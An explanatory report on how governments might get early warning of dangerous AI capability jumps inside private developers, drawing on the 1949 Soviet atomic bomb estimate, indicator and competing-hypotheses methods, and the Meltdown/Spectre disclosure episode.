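# Government early warning of dangerous AI capability jumps held by private developers

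## What developers know first and what early warning means

Government early warning of dangerous AI capabilities is the effort by states to learn, early enough to prepare, that an AI system has gained or may soon gain an ability that threatens national security or public safety. The abilities that worry officials most include finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to build biological weapons, and automating AI research. Private companies build almost all of the systems that could have these abilities. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their employees usually encounter a new ability weeks or months before anyone outside does, and in most circumstances the company does not have to tell a government.

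*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) traces the dominant concepts of intelligence warning to the Cold War, when US analysts watched the Soviet Union for signs of a sudden conventional or nuclear attack. The agencies existed to uncover a hostile state's secrets. With AI, by contrast, the secret often belongs to a domestic company that has broken no law and has not yet released anything.

### From training to release

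A developer trains a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data on thousands of specialised chips. The developer knows the size of the run, the data and the methods, and it saves intermediate copies of the model that its staff can test during training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that nobody, including the developer, knows beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Satellite images and power connections help outsiders locate these centres, but do not show which model is in training or how well it is doing.

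Staff then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test. A model that fails with a plain prompt may pass with better tools or more attempts, so a test score shows only the minimum the model can do. This makes it hard to say when a company discovered a capability, since it can hold a model for weeks before anyone runs the test that reveals it. Barnett adds that standard tests often miss important capabilities and that a score is hard to translate into a level of risk. Outsiders see none of this work unless the company publishes it or invites them in.

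Many developers use a model internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that built it. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let the model read the company's code or start training runs. The internal version can therefore be more dangerous than the one customers later get. It also keeps changing as engineers train it further on company data and connect it to new tools, so an assessment made in January may be out of date by March. A model used only internally gives outsiders none of the signals they get from a public product through user reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and the attention of rivals.

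The length of this stage varies. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, a precedent cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used internally before release. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the undisclosed models of early 2026 about two months ahead of the best public ones. It attributes the delay to routine work, since engineers need weeks to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheap enough to sell.

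The delay may grow or become permanent. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small and these are predictions. Interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

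Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, though not always fully. The company may give access only to chosen partners, or sell a weaker version and withhold the stronger one. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models, which have strong hacking ability, and sold Fable, a version with reduced capabilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its release cannot be undone.

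### Detection and anticipation

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger or earlier than observers expected. The same result may therefore look routine to staff who watched intermediate versions improve for months but shock a minister who reads about it in the news. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, define a related idea by its consequences: a strategic technological surprise unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic field and so requires a major response. A jump that exposed hospital networks to cheap attacks would probably meet this definition, while a jump in puzzle-solving would not.

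Strategic warning is a judgment that a serious threat may be forming, given to decision-makers in time for them to act. Davis (2002), writing for the CIA's training school, distinguishes it from tactical warning, which concerns when, where and how a particular attack will come. Some writers reserve "strategic warning" for a judgment that an enemy has probably decided to use force, and Proctor would retire both terms because writers use them in contradictory ways. Davis's broader sense suits AI because it covers a change in the level of danger even when no attacker has yet been identified. The traditional definition of a threat as capability plus hostile intent suits AI less well, because the developer intends no attack. The danger comes from whoever obtains the capability next, or from a failure to control the system.

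A government can reach such a judgment by detection, which is establishing that a capability already exists, or by anticipation, which is judging beforehand that it is likely to appear and roughly when. Detection requires access to the model, its test results, or people who have seen either, which gives the developer an overwhelming advantage. Anticipation draws on trends that outsiders can follow too. Langan Riekhof and Lin hold that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of new technologies, and that the hard part is picking out the few that matter. Analysts make such forecasts more rigorous with indicators, which are developments listed in advance that would suggest a threat is forming.

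An official can anticipate automated hacking in general without knowing that a particular company achieved it last week. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that advanced hacking ability of the kind found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was months away from broad availability. The warning combined knowledge of an existing ability with a forecast of its spread.

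### Warning time

Davis says a warning must come early enough for officials to take protective action and be credible enough to persuade them to take it. It is hard to meet both conditions, because convincing evidence tends to arrive late. He also reports that a 1996 working group on intelligence reform judged warning by how prepared the country was when harm came, rather than by whether it was surprised. By that measure, a government that repaired its hospital and power networks without foreseeing a new model has done better than one that predicted the model but left the networks as they were.

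Leaders have often failed to heed clear warnings. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, cites the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as cases in which agencies produced clear warnings that leaders, intent on other policies, did not widely recognize. One explanation, from The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, is that a leader who acts on a false alarm suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one spreads across the institution. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

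Simple arithmetic shows whether a warning came early enough. Count from the day a developer discovers a capability. The disclosure lag, L, is the number of days until it tells the government. H is the number of days until someone could do harm with the capability. The warning time, W, is what remains:

W = H − L

A warning is early enough only if the government can understand it, decide on a response and carry out the defence, all within W.

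Suppose a developer finds on day 0 that its model can break into widely used software, and tells the government on day 60. A rival completes an equivalent model on day 180, and repairing the exposed systems takes 150 days. The warning time is 180 − 60, or 120 days. Even if officials understood the report and chose a response immediately, the repairs would end on day 210, 30 days after the rival completed its model. If understanding and deciding took 20 days, the developer would have had to report by day 10 for the repairs to finish by day 180. The table shows variations of this case, with no time included for understanding or deciding.

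| Case | Disclosure | Harm possible | Warning time | Margin after 150 days of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Day 60 | Day 180 | 120 days | 30 days short |
| Developer reports at once | Day 0 | Day 180 | 180 days | 30 days to spare |
| Rival needs two months more | Day 60 | Day 240 | 180 days | 30 days to spare |
| Thief copies the model on day 90 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days | 120 days short |

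Disclosing sixty days earlier and delaying the rival by sixty days add the same margin, so a developer's computer security matters as much to warning as its willingness to talk. H is also the least certain number in the sum. It depends on the earliest of theft, release and imitation, and officials can only estimate it. Imitation can come from unexpected sources. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, said it could reach Mythos-level performance by switching between publicly available models.

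This arithmetic is simplified in other ways. Harm is rarely all or nothing, so 120 days spent on the most exposed systems might prevent most of the damage. A government could also act on a forecast. If it began repairs on day 30, it would finish on day 180 despite the late report. A report sent to the wrong office, however, does not give the government usable time. *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo's classic text on warning, holds that warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker, who must know that he has received it.

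### A domestic company as an object of warning

US intelligence agencies exist to watch foreign adversaries. *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the central directive on their work, calls for information on the capabilities and intentions of foreign powers, organizations and persons. It also obliges the agencies to protect the legal rights of US persons, a term that covers companies incorporated in the United States as well as citizens. Section 2.3 allows agencies to collect, keep or share information about US persons only under set procedures. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) identifies the order and each agency's guidelines, which the Attorney General approves, as the primary rules in this area. Recruiting a source inside an American company to learn what its model can do is not ordinary work for a US spy agency, as it would be at a laboratory in Shanghai.

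When the agencies deal with American AI companies, it is usually to protect them. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials had urged the House Intelligence Committee to put more resources into that task. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the partnerships are limited to willing companies. Other hazardous industries have civilian regulators with the right to inspect their work. Kwon and Casper point to the nuclear inspectors stationed at power plants and to the trial protocols that drug companies must file before they begin testing.

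Only parts of such a system exist for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to send state officials a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The European Union's code of practice calls for detailed reports on a model's capabilities once the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, that neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a review, and that the company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A capability jump that has hurt nobody may not count as an incident, so a developer could wait until the next quarterly summary to report it. In the example above, that could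 push disclosure from day 60 to day 90. Federal policy rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up government testing before release. Participation is voluntary, and the America First Policy Institute notes that the framework applies to models a company plans to release, which leaves out those it keeps in-house.

### How much governments should see

Barnett makes the most pressing argument for visibility. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, and he asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide they must. He argues that restraint is far easier before a model is trained than after. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which a state can find and monitor. Once trained, the model can run on a single small cluster, and no developer can prove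 that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett describes four ways of losing the option. Chips may spread too widely to track. Better algorithms, or training divided among many small sites, may make it possible to develop dangerous models on unmonitored computers. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Someone may build or release a catastrophically dangerous model. Politics may also turn against restraint as societies come to depend on AI and its makers gain influence. He considers several of these developments almost impossible to reverse, and warns that without visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He proposes requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, protecting whistleblowers, and considering resident inspectors.

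Barnett holds that no reliable indicators precede the point of no return. If he is right, mandatory reports would help officials detect what exists but not how close the threshold is. He therefore wants governments to act before the evidence is in. The America First Policy Institute also wants officials to know about undisclosed models, but for nearly opposite reasons. It wants the government to have the strongest models for defence and to keep them from China.

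Opponents fear that a government able to monitor a laboratory will end up directing it, and that the paperwork will slow useful research. They can point to the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department learned that users could bypass the safeguards on two Anthropic models and barred foreign persons from using them. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until the department relented. Just Security observes that future models from any company could face similar action. Some advocates of restraint share part of the worry. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a government-run AI project. They also credit light regulation with quick economic benefits, though they consider it untenable. Kwon and Casper, who want to close the gaps in oversight, accept that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research,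 since using a model in-house and developing it further are often the same activity.

Early warning depends heavily on whether officials can receive bad news about a model without immediately trying to take control of it. A developer that expects a report to lead to a shutdown has a reason to test less thoroughly or report later, so a duty to disclose could delay warnings instead of speeding them up.

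## The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 and the methods of warning analysis

After the Second World War the United States had to judge how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. The Soviet state held the decisive information and had strong reasons to hide it. American analysts put the most probable date almost four years too late, but an American aircraft picked up traces of the first test within five days. The forecast and the detection came from different organizations using different methods. Many of the documents are now public.

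### The estimate and the test

In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, director of the Central Intelligence Agency, sent President Truman a forecast of when the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The intelligence agencies of the State, Army and Air Force departments agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission. Hillenkoetter conceded that nobody could determine the exact state of the Soviet project, and that his analysts were extrapolating from American, British and Canadian experience.

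CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecast to October 1946, when analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 and called any such projection "at best educated guesswork". Over the next two years they leaned towards 1953, and their projections became, in Steury's words, "more precise but less accurate". On 24 August 1949 the agency recirculated the dates it had forecast in 1948. Five days later the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

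The Soviet Union did not announce its test, but the US Air Force had been responsible since 1947 for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Its weather planes carried filter papers that caught radioactive dust. According to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's in-house journal, technicians measured each paper after the flight, and a reading above 50 counts a minute set off an alert. The Air Force had lowered that threshold from 100 only on 1 August 1949. On 3 September, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a paper that measured 85 counts a minute, and a companion paper from the same flight measured 153.

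This was the system's 112th alert. According to Burr (2009), natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The staff still treated each alert as a possible bomb. After this one, they plotted how fast the radioactivity decayed and sent samples to Tracerlab, a private contractor. They also ordered 92 special flights in two weeks, which brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. The United States alerted Britain, which sent up its own planes north of Scotland. Chemists at Los Alamos and at the Naval Research Laboratory, which had been collecting rainwater in Alaska, confirmed the finding separately.

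Hillenkoetter told Truman about the unexplained radioactivity on 9 September. A panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had run US military research during the war, concluded that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The government learned of the capability between 5 and 25 days after the test, depending on how much certainty is required.

The United States had more time than the public shock suggested. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so the United States had about two years of warning before even a small nuclear attack. American officials could not know this, and Air Force intelligence believed that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. The discovery helped prompt NSC 68, a report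 of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. The political harm came sooner than the military threat. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South, which began in June 1950.

The detection system had nearly lost its funding. Officials had cut its first research request from $30 million to $6 million. On 16 September, while chemists were still working on the Soviet debris, a Pentagon research board ordered a halt to further spending. Its chairman reversed the order once he learned what the system had found.

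### Why anticipation failed

CIA analysts used the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. Assuming the American pace from there, they estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb by January 1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one about four months before that date. The analysts' mistake was to treat this worst case as remote and move further from it over the following year. A former intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes warning, which deals in vulnerabilities and possibilities, from forecasting, which deals in likelihoods and is much harder. Truman received a forecast, whereas a warning would have included the possibility of a bomb by early 1950 and raised the question of how the country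 would respond.

The analysts leaned towards 1953 because they thought the Soviets lacked uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys showed little uranium in Soviet territory. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, including ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

Evidence against the ore theory arrived early. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The engineer later supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a uranium plant near Moscow, and CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable for producing uranium metal. From these quantities analysts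 calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They set the estimate aside because a project of that size would need more ore than they believed the Soviets had.

The American timetable also left out what the Soviets had gained from others. They had the published official history of the American project, German scientists, spies inside the wartime laboratories, and the knowledge that a bomb could work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the most important spy. The Lyncean Group, a science society in San Diego, notes that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* says that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet programme, telephoned an observer who had seen American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" CIA analysts thought espionage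 had brought the Soviets no benefit, and Steury finds that they still thought so in July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest.

Stolen designs explain only part of the error. Burr estimates that they saved the Soviets a year or two. Even with two more years of work, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in the summer of 1951, nearly two years before mid-1953, the CIA's most probable date. The ore theory and inattention probably account for the rest. The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. It was also cut off from the people working on detection. On 20 September, after Bush's panel had reached its verdict, the office issued a paper that again gave mid-1953.

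### Indicators, signals and noise

American agencies began writing indicator lists around 1948 to watch for preparations for a Soviet attack. Grabo, who worked on strategic warning from 1949 until she retired in 1980, describes how analysts build one. They start with what any country must do before it attacks, such as supplying its troops and putting them on alert. They refine the list with what they know of the particular country's military doctrine and, best of all, with what it did in its last real crisis. They then break each broad item into things someone could observe, so "mobilization" may become a dozen entries. The list goes to the people who gather information.

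Whatever analysts find is an indication, whether it is a confirmed fact, a rumour, or the absence of something normal. They enter each one in a chronology under the date when the event happened, not the date when the report arrived. Reports that seemed unrelated may then turn out to describe steps taken in the same week. Grabo considers the chronology the analyst's most useful tool, but says few people keep one because it takes so much time.

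She acknowledges that even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the steps on a list, and that collectors can expect to see only a fraction of those. She writes that ticking off items has never produced a warning. Agencies once sorted the entries into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but largely gave this up. A step that seems to signal an imminent attack can come months before it. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had deployed to the border in early May and waited there.

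In *Pearl Harbor*, her 1962 study of the Japanese attack, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why people miss indications they already have. She distinguished signals, the pieces of information that point to the real danger, from noise, the much larger mass that points elsewhere. She showed that several US agencies each held part of the evidence in 1941, but other reports pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some signals, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar threats.

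His phrase describes the calcium reports better than the idea of noise does. Analysts noticed the reports and correctly worked out what they implied, so a longer list of indicators would not have helped them. They rejected the conclusion because it contradicted a number they trusted more.

### Competing hypotheses, red teams and scenarios

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied the psychology of intelligence analysis, devised a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the significant evidence in a table. For each piece of evidence, the analyst asks which explanations it contradicts. Evidence that fits all of them gets no weight, however striking it is. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks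 whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and identifies what future finding would overturn it.

The memorandum that Hillenkoetter gave Truman on 9 September 1949 contains the first step of Heuer's method, decades before Heuer described it. In the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), Hillenkoetter listed four possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant. A volcano was a serious possibility because one had been active in the islands north of Japan on 2 September. The table applies the rest of Heuer's method to the evidence scientists gathered afterwards.

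| Evidence | Atomic explosion | Volcano | Hanford gases | Soviet plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity far above normal | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Winds lead back to Asia in late August | Fits | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |
| Samples contain fresh products of nuclear fission | Fits | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Proportions of those products give a single date | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts |
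| Plutonium in rainwater has the composition left by an explosion | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts |

The chemistry provides most of the evidence for choosing between the explanations, because a reactor builds up fission products over months, while a bomb makes them all at once. The radioactivity that caused the alarm is equally likely under each explanation. The plutonium result came only after Truman's announcement.

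Analysts using Heuer's method can choose only among the explanations they have listed, so they use scenarios and red teams to lengthen the list. In a scenario exercise, officials work through an imagined event and discover which decisions, powers and supplies they lack. A red team plays the rival. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest giving scientists and engineers a competitor's constraints and asking them to find a way round those limits, if possible by building a prototype. A red team in 1948 might have asked how soon it could build a bomb with poor ore, German chemists and stolen drawings.

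They warn that such exercises fail when participants playing the rival act as they themselves would. Technical skill does not prevent this mistake: the CIA's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the wartime bomb project, but they still assumed that the Soviets would repeat the American programme at the American pace.

### What an alarm is worth

An indicator that usually catches the danger can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that the chance of an AI capability jump in any quarter is 2%. An indicator sounds in 80% of the quarters that contain a jump, and also in 10% of the quiet ones. In 1,000 quarters there will be 20 jumps, and the indicator will catch 16 of them. It will also sound in 98 of the 980 quiet quarters. Only 16 of its 114 alarms are real:

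P(jump | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%

The alarm raises the probability of a jump sevenfold, but about six of every seven alarms are still false. Suppose a second indicator, B, is as accurate as the first, A, and its errors are independent of A's. On average, B also sounds for 12.8 of the 16 real alarms and 9.8 of the 98 false ones. When both sound, the chance of a jump is 12.8 / 22.6, or about 57%.

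| Indicator A | Indicator B | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | Not available | 14% |
| Sounds | Sounds | 57% |
| Sounds | Silent | 3.5% |
| Silent | Silent | 0.1% |

A government that acts only when both indicators sound will miss 36% of jumps, against 20% with one. The gain from a second indicator also depends on the two being independent. Two newspaper stories based on one employee's boast, for example, count as one indicator. If B sounded in half of A's false alarms because both drew on the same rumour, the chance of a jump after two alarms would be only 21%.

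The result is just as sensitive to the starting figure. If jumps occur in one quarter out of ten, which may be closer to the truth for AI in 2026, a single alarm means a 47% chance that a jump has occurred. There is too little historical data to settle the starting figure, so analysts should state openly which one they use.

The Air Force's detection system in 1949 shows how to act on alarms that are usually false. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts was real, and the Air Force had just halved the threshold on its airborne filters, which could only increase the number of false alerts. These were manageable because an alert led to more flights and laboratory tests before anyone took it to the President. An alarm with a 14% chance of being real similarly justifies inexpensive checks. It also justifies a precaution that, if the alarm is real, would prevent damage of more than about seven times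 the precaution's cost.

### Surprise despite warning

An accurate estimate of the odds is useless if leaders do not act on it. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Betts examined Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts and found many missed chances to respond to unmistakable warnings. He concluded that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

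Grabo's account of Korea supports him. Allied troops first met Chinese forces there around late October 1950 and took prisoners. On 15 November an interagency committee gave what she calls a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention. No commander halted the advance or prepared defences, and the Chinese offensive struck eleven days later. One reason for such inaction, according to a passage by Schelling quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), is that people hold back until they feel certain that the moment to act has come, by which time it has usually passed. Repeated false alarms may be another reason, because they give leaders some grounds for disbelieving the next warning.

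If Betts is right, money spent on better indicators may be wasted, but his critics have several replies. One is that histories of disaster leave out the attacks that warning prevented. The US Army War College's War Room, in its introduction to an interview with Betts, describes these as far more numerous. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, so a procedure can be worth having even if it only reduces the damage. Grabo puts part of the blame for failed warnings on the people who give them, because they bury the ominous sentence in a long text or soften it to get every agency's agreement, and later cite it as proof that they gave notice.

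The Soviet bomb does not fit Betts's pattern, because Truman had no warning to disbelieve. His analysts told him that the danger was years away. Even so, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for a detection system to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and the Air Force had one running while its own briefing chart still gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet test. No one had to convince a President in the middle of a crisis. Betts's argument is strongest against warnings that require a leader to make a large, costly decision at once, and much weaker where officials have agreed beforehand that a given alarm triggers a given modest step.

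### The Hoover framework

Much of this literature concerns an enemy who plans an attack. Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution in May 2026, try to extend it to technology. In their framework, the actor's identity and intent can matter less than the size of the effect, and some disruptions have no perpetrator. An event counts as a surprise only if it surprises the decision-makers responsible for the matter. This explains how the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 could shock policymakers in 2025 without surprising most AI researchers.

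They sort surprises by the stage of a technology's life. A scientific breakthrough may come unexpectedly, though they think this is rare. An expected technology may arrive early. People may find an unintended use for it, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they fitted hobby drones with grenades. A technology may also spread before there are rules for it, do harm in an unrelated field years later, or combine with other technologies with effects nobody foresaw. AI could cause surprise at several of these stages in succession. For example, a model might become good at hacking a year earlier than forecast, and then a second company might release the same ability for free.

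They rightly class the Soviet bomb as a surprise of timing, but say that it came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. It came less than four years earlier than the July 1948 estimate they cite had predicted.

A more serious weakness is the framework's test for what counts as strategic. A surprise qualifies if it warrants a major response, and the two writers accept that policymakers have some discretion in deciding this. A government that ignores a dangerous development could therefore argue that the development was never strategic. The writers partly address this by asking that reviews examine why leaders had no plan, as well as why analysts gave no warning.

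Their advice gives preparation as much weight as foresight. Governments should form a trusted team of experts before a crisis, appoint someone to argue for taking unlikely dangers seriously, and rehearse their responses. They also recommend using AI to generate scenarios and run war games quickly. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, is more doubtful about AI. He expects it to improve planning and short-term forecasts but not to end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing, corrupted or restricted by classification rules.

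### When the holder is a company

The method that detected the Soviet test in 1949 is the one least applicable to AI. A nuclear test in the open air throws debris into winds that cross borders, and the Air Force could collect that debris on filter paper without anyone's consent. A developer can test a dangerous AI model without leaving any trace outside its data centre, so detection depends on access to the developer.

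Outside analysts can estimate a developer's progress from its stock of chips, much as the CIA estimated Soviet progress from uranium ore. Both estimates come out too low when engineers learn to do more with poor materials. A leading developer's timetable can also mislead analysts, as the American one did for the Soviet bomb. If a frontier developer took two years to reach some capability, a rival that knows the capability is possible, hires away staff or steals the model may need far less time.

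Indicator lists need rebuilding for AI because they depend on the contrast between normal and abnormal behaviour. For Grabo, a sudden and expensive military build-up is often the best evidence of intent, since states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. But AI companies are always building up, and a sign that is as common in quiet periods as in dangerous ones does not change the odds of danger. Useful indicators would be departures from a company's own routine, such as an abrupt restriction on which employees may use a new model. Some writers have begun to draft such lists for AI.

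Analysts watching a company can mostly drop the question that occupied Grabo's generation, which was whether the adversary meant to attack. This makes some of their work easier but also removes a check on false alarms. Cold War analysts could discount a threatening capability if they had good reason to think its owner peaceful. A developer's good intentions give analysts much less reason to do so, because someone who doesn't share them could steal the capability.

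The method of weighing competing hypotheses transfers well to AI. If a model's score on a hacking test doubles, the result fits four explanations: the model really improved, the test questions leaked into its training data, the testers drew out an ability that earlier models already had, or the company is exaggerating. Outsiders could distinguish most of these by running fresh problems on both the new model and the old one, but that again requires access to both models.

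Red teams may work better on AI companies than they did on the Soviet Union. (AI developers also use the term for people who attack a model to find its flaws.) A government can hire engineers who recently left a frontier developer and ask what they would attempt next with a given number of chips, whereas the CIA in 1948 had no one who had worked on the Soviet bomb. Scenario exercises require even less cooperation, since officials can rehearse their response to a wave of attacks on hospital networks without knowing which company's model will make the attacks possible.

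## Processor flaws, China's reporting rule and the incentives to disclose

Makers of computer hardware and software faced the disclosure problem long before AI developers did. When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used product, the maker usually hears first and needs weeks or months to fix it. Anyone else who learns of the flaw in that time can use it to break into computers. The United States mostly lets companies decide whether to tell the government, but since 2021 China has required them to report flaws to the state within 48 hours.

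### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. This leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, let attackers use those traces to work out the contents of protected memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaws affected almost every computer made in the previous 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). Attackers first had to run code on the machine, so cloud services, where many customers share one computer, were most at risk.

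Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, discovered the problem, as did researchers working independently at several universities and companies. Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017. It normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but it extended this deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies.

Over the following months, a core group of companies developed the repairs, according to Intel's letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Intel, 2018). Intel then told selected computer makers and cloud providers about the flaws, on condition that they keep this secret until 9 January. It needed their help because it sells components and cannot update most finished computers itself. The recipients included the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CyberScoop's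 *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018). A Senate committee later confirmed that Huawei had also known in advance.

Intel did not tell US-CERT, the federal team that warned government and industry about computer security problems, before the flaws became public. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but outsiders noticed that the makers of operating systems were preparing unusual fixes. Press reports followed, and Google published the details on 3 January. US-CERT learned of the flaws that day, when the public did, at least 187 days after Intel. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reported that none of the seven companies that answered the House committee's questions had told US-CERT before publication. They also had not told the CERT Coordination Center, a federally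 funded team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle flaws affecting many products.

Some officials elsewhere in the government may have known, but the team responsible for warning everyone else was not informed. John Thune, who chaired the Senate hearing in July 2018, said only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January. Accounts of ARM's testimony conflict. MeriTalk reported that ARM said it had notified the government before publication, though after its own customers. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that ARM had told some customers within ten days but had not told officials, because the flaws were so complex and unprecedented.

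Intel defended its silence by saying that nobody appeared to have exploited the flaws, and that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without speeding up the repairs. It also judged the danger to industrial control systems to be low, since most of them do not run unfamiliar code. The apparent lack of exploitation is a poor reason to withhold a warning, because a warning is most useful before anyone has exploited the flaw, but the risk of a leak is a stronger reason.

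In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his Senate testimony for the CERT Coordination Center, Manion (2018) said he knew of no leak by the Homeland Security teams that handle vulnerability reports. Organizations that his centre had told in confidence had caused a few leaks in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Information about Meltdown and Spectre had begun to appear in public by November 2017 anyway, and he thought such a large secret was unlikely to last.

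Manion also reported a concern about fairness. A government can be both a company's customer and its regulator, and a company that sells worldwide has to decide which governments to tell. Microsoft runs a programme that gives qualifying governments five days' notice of flaws. Because Meltdown and Spectre became public six days earlier than planned, even that programme would have given governments no warning.

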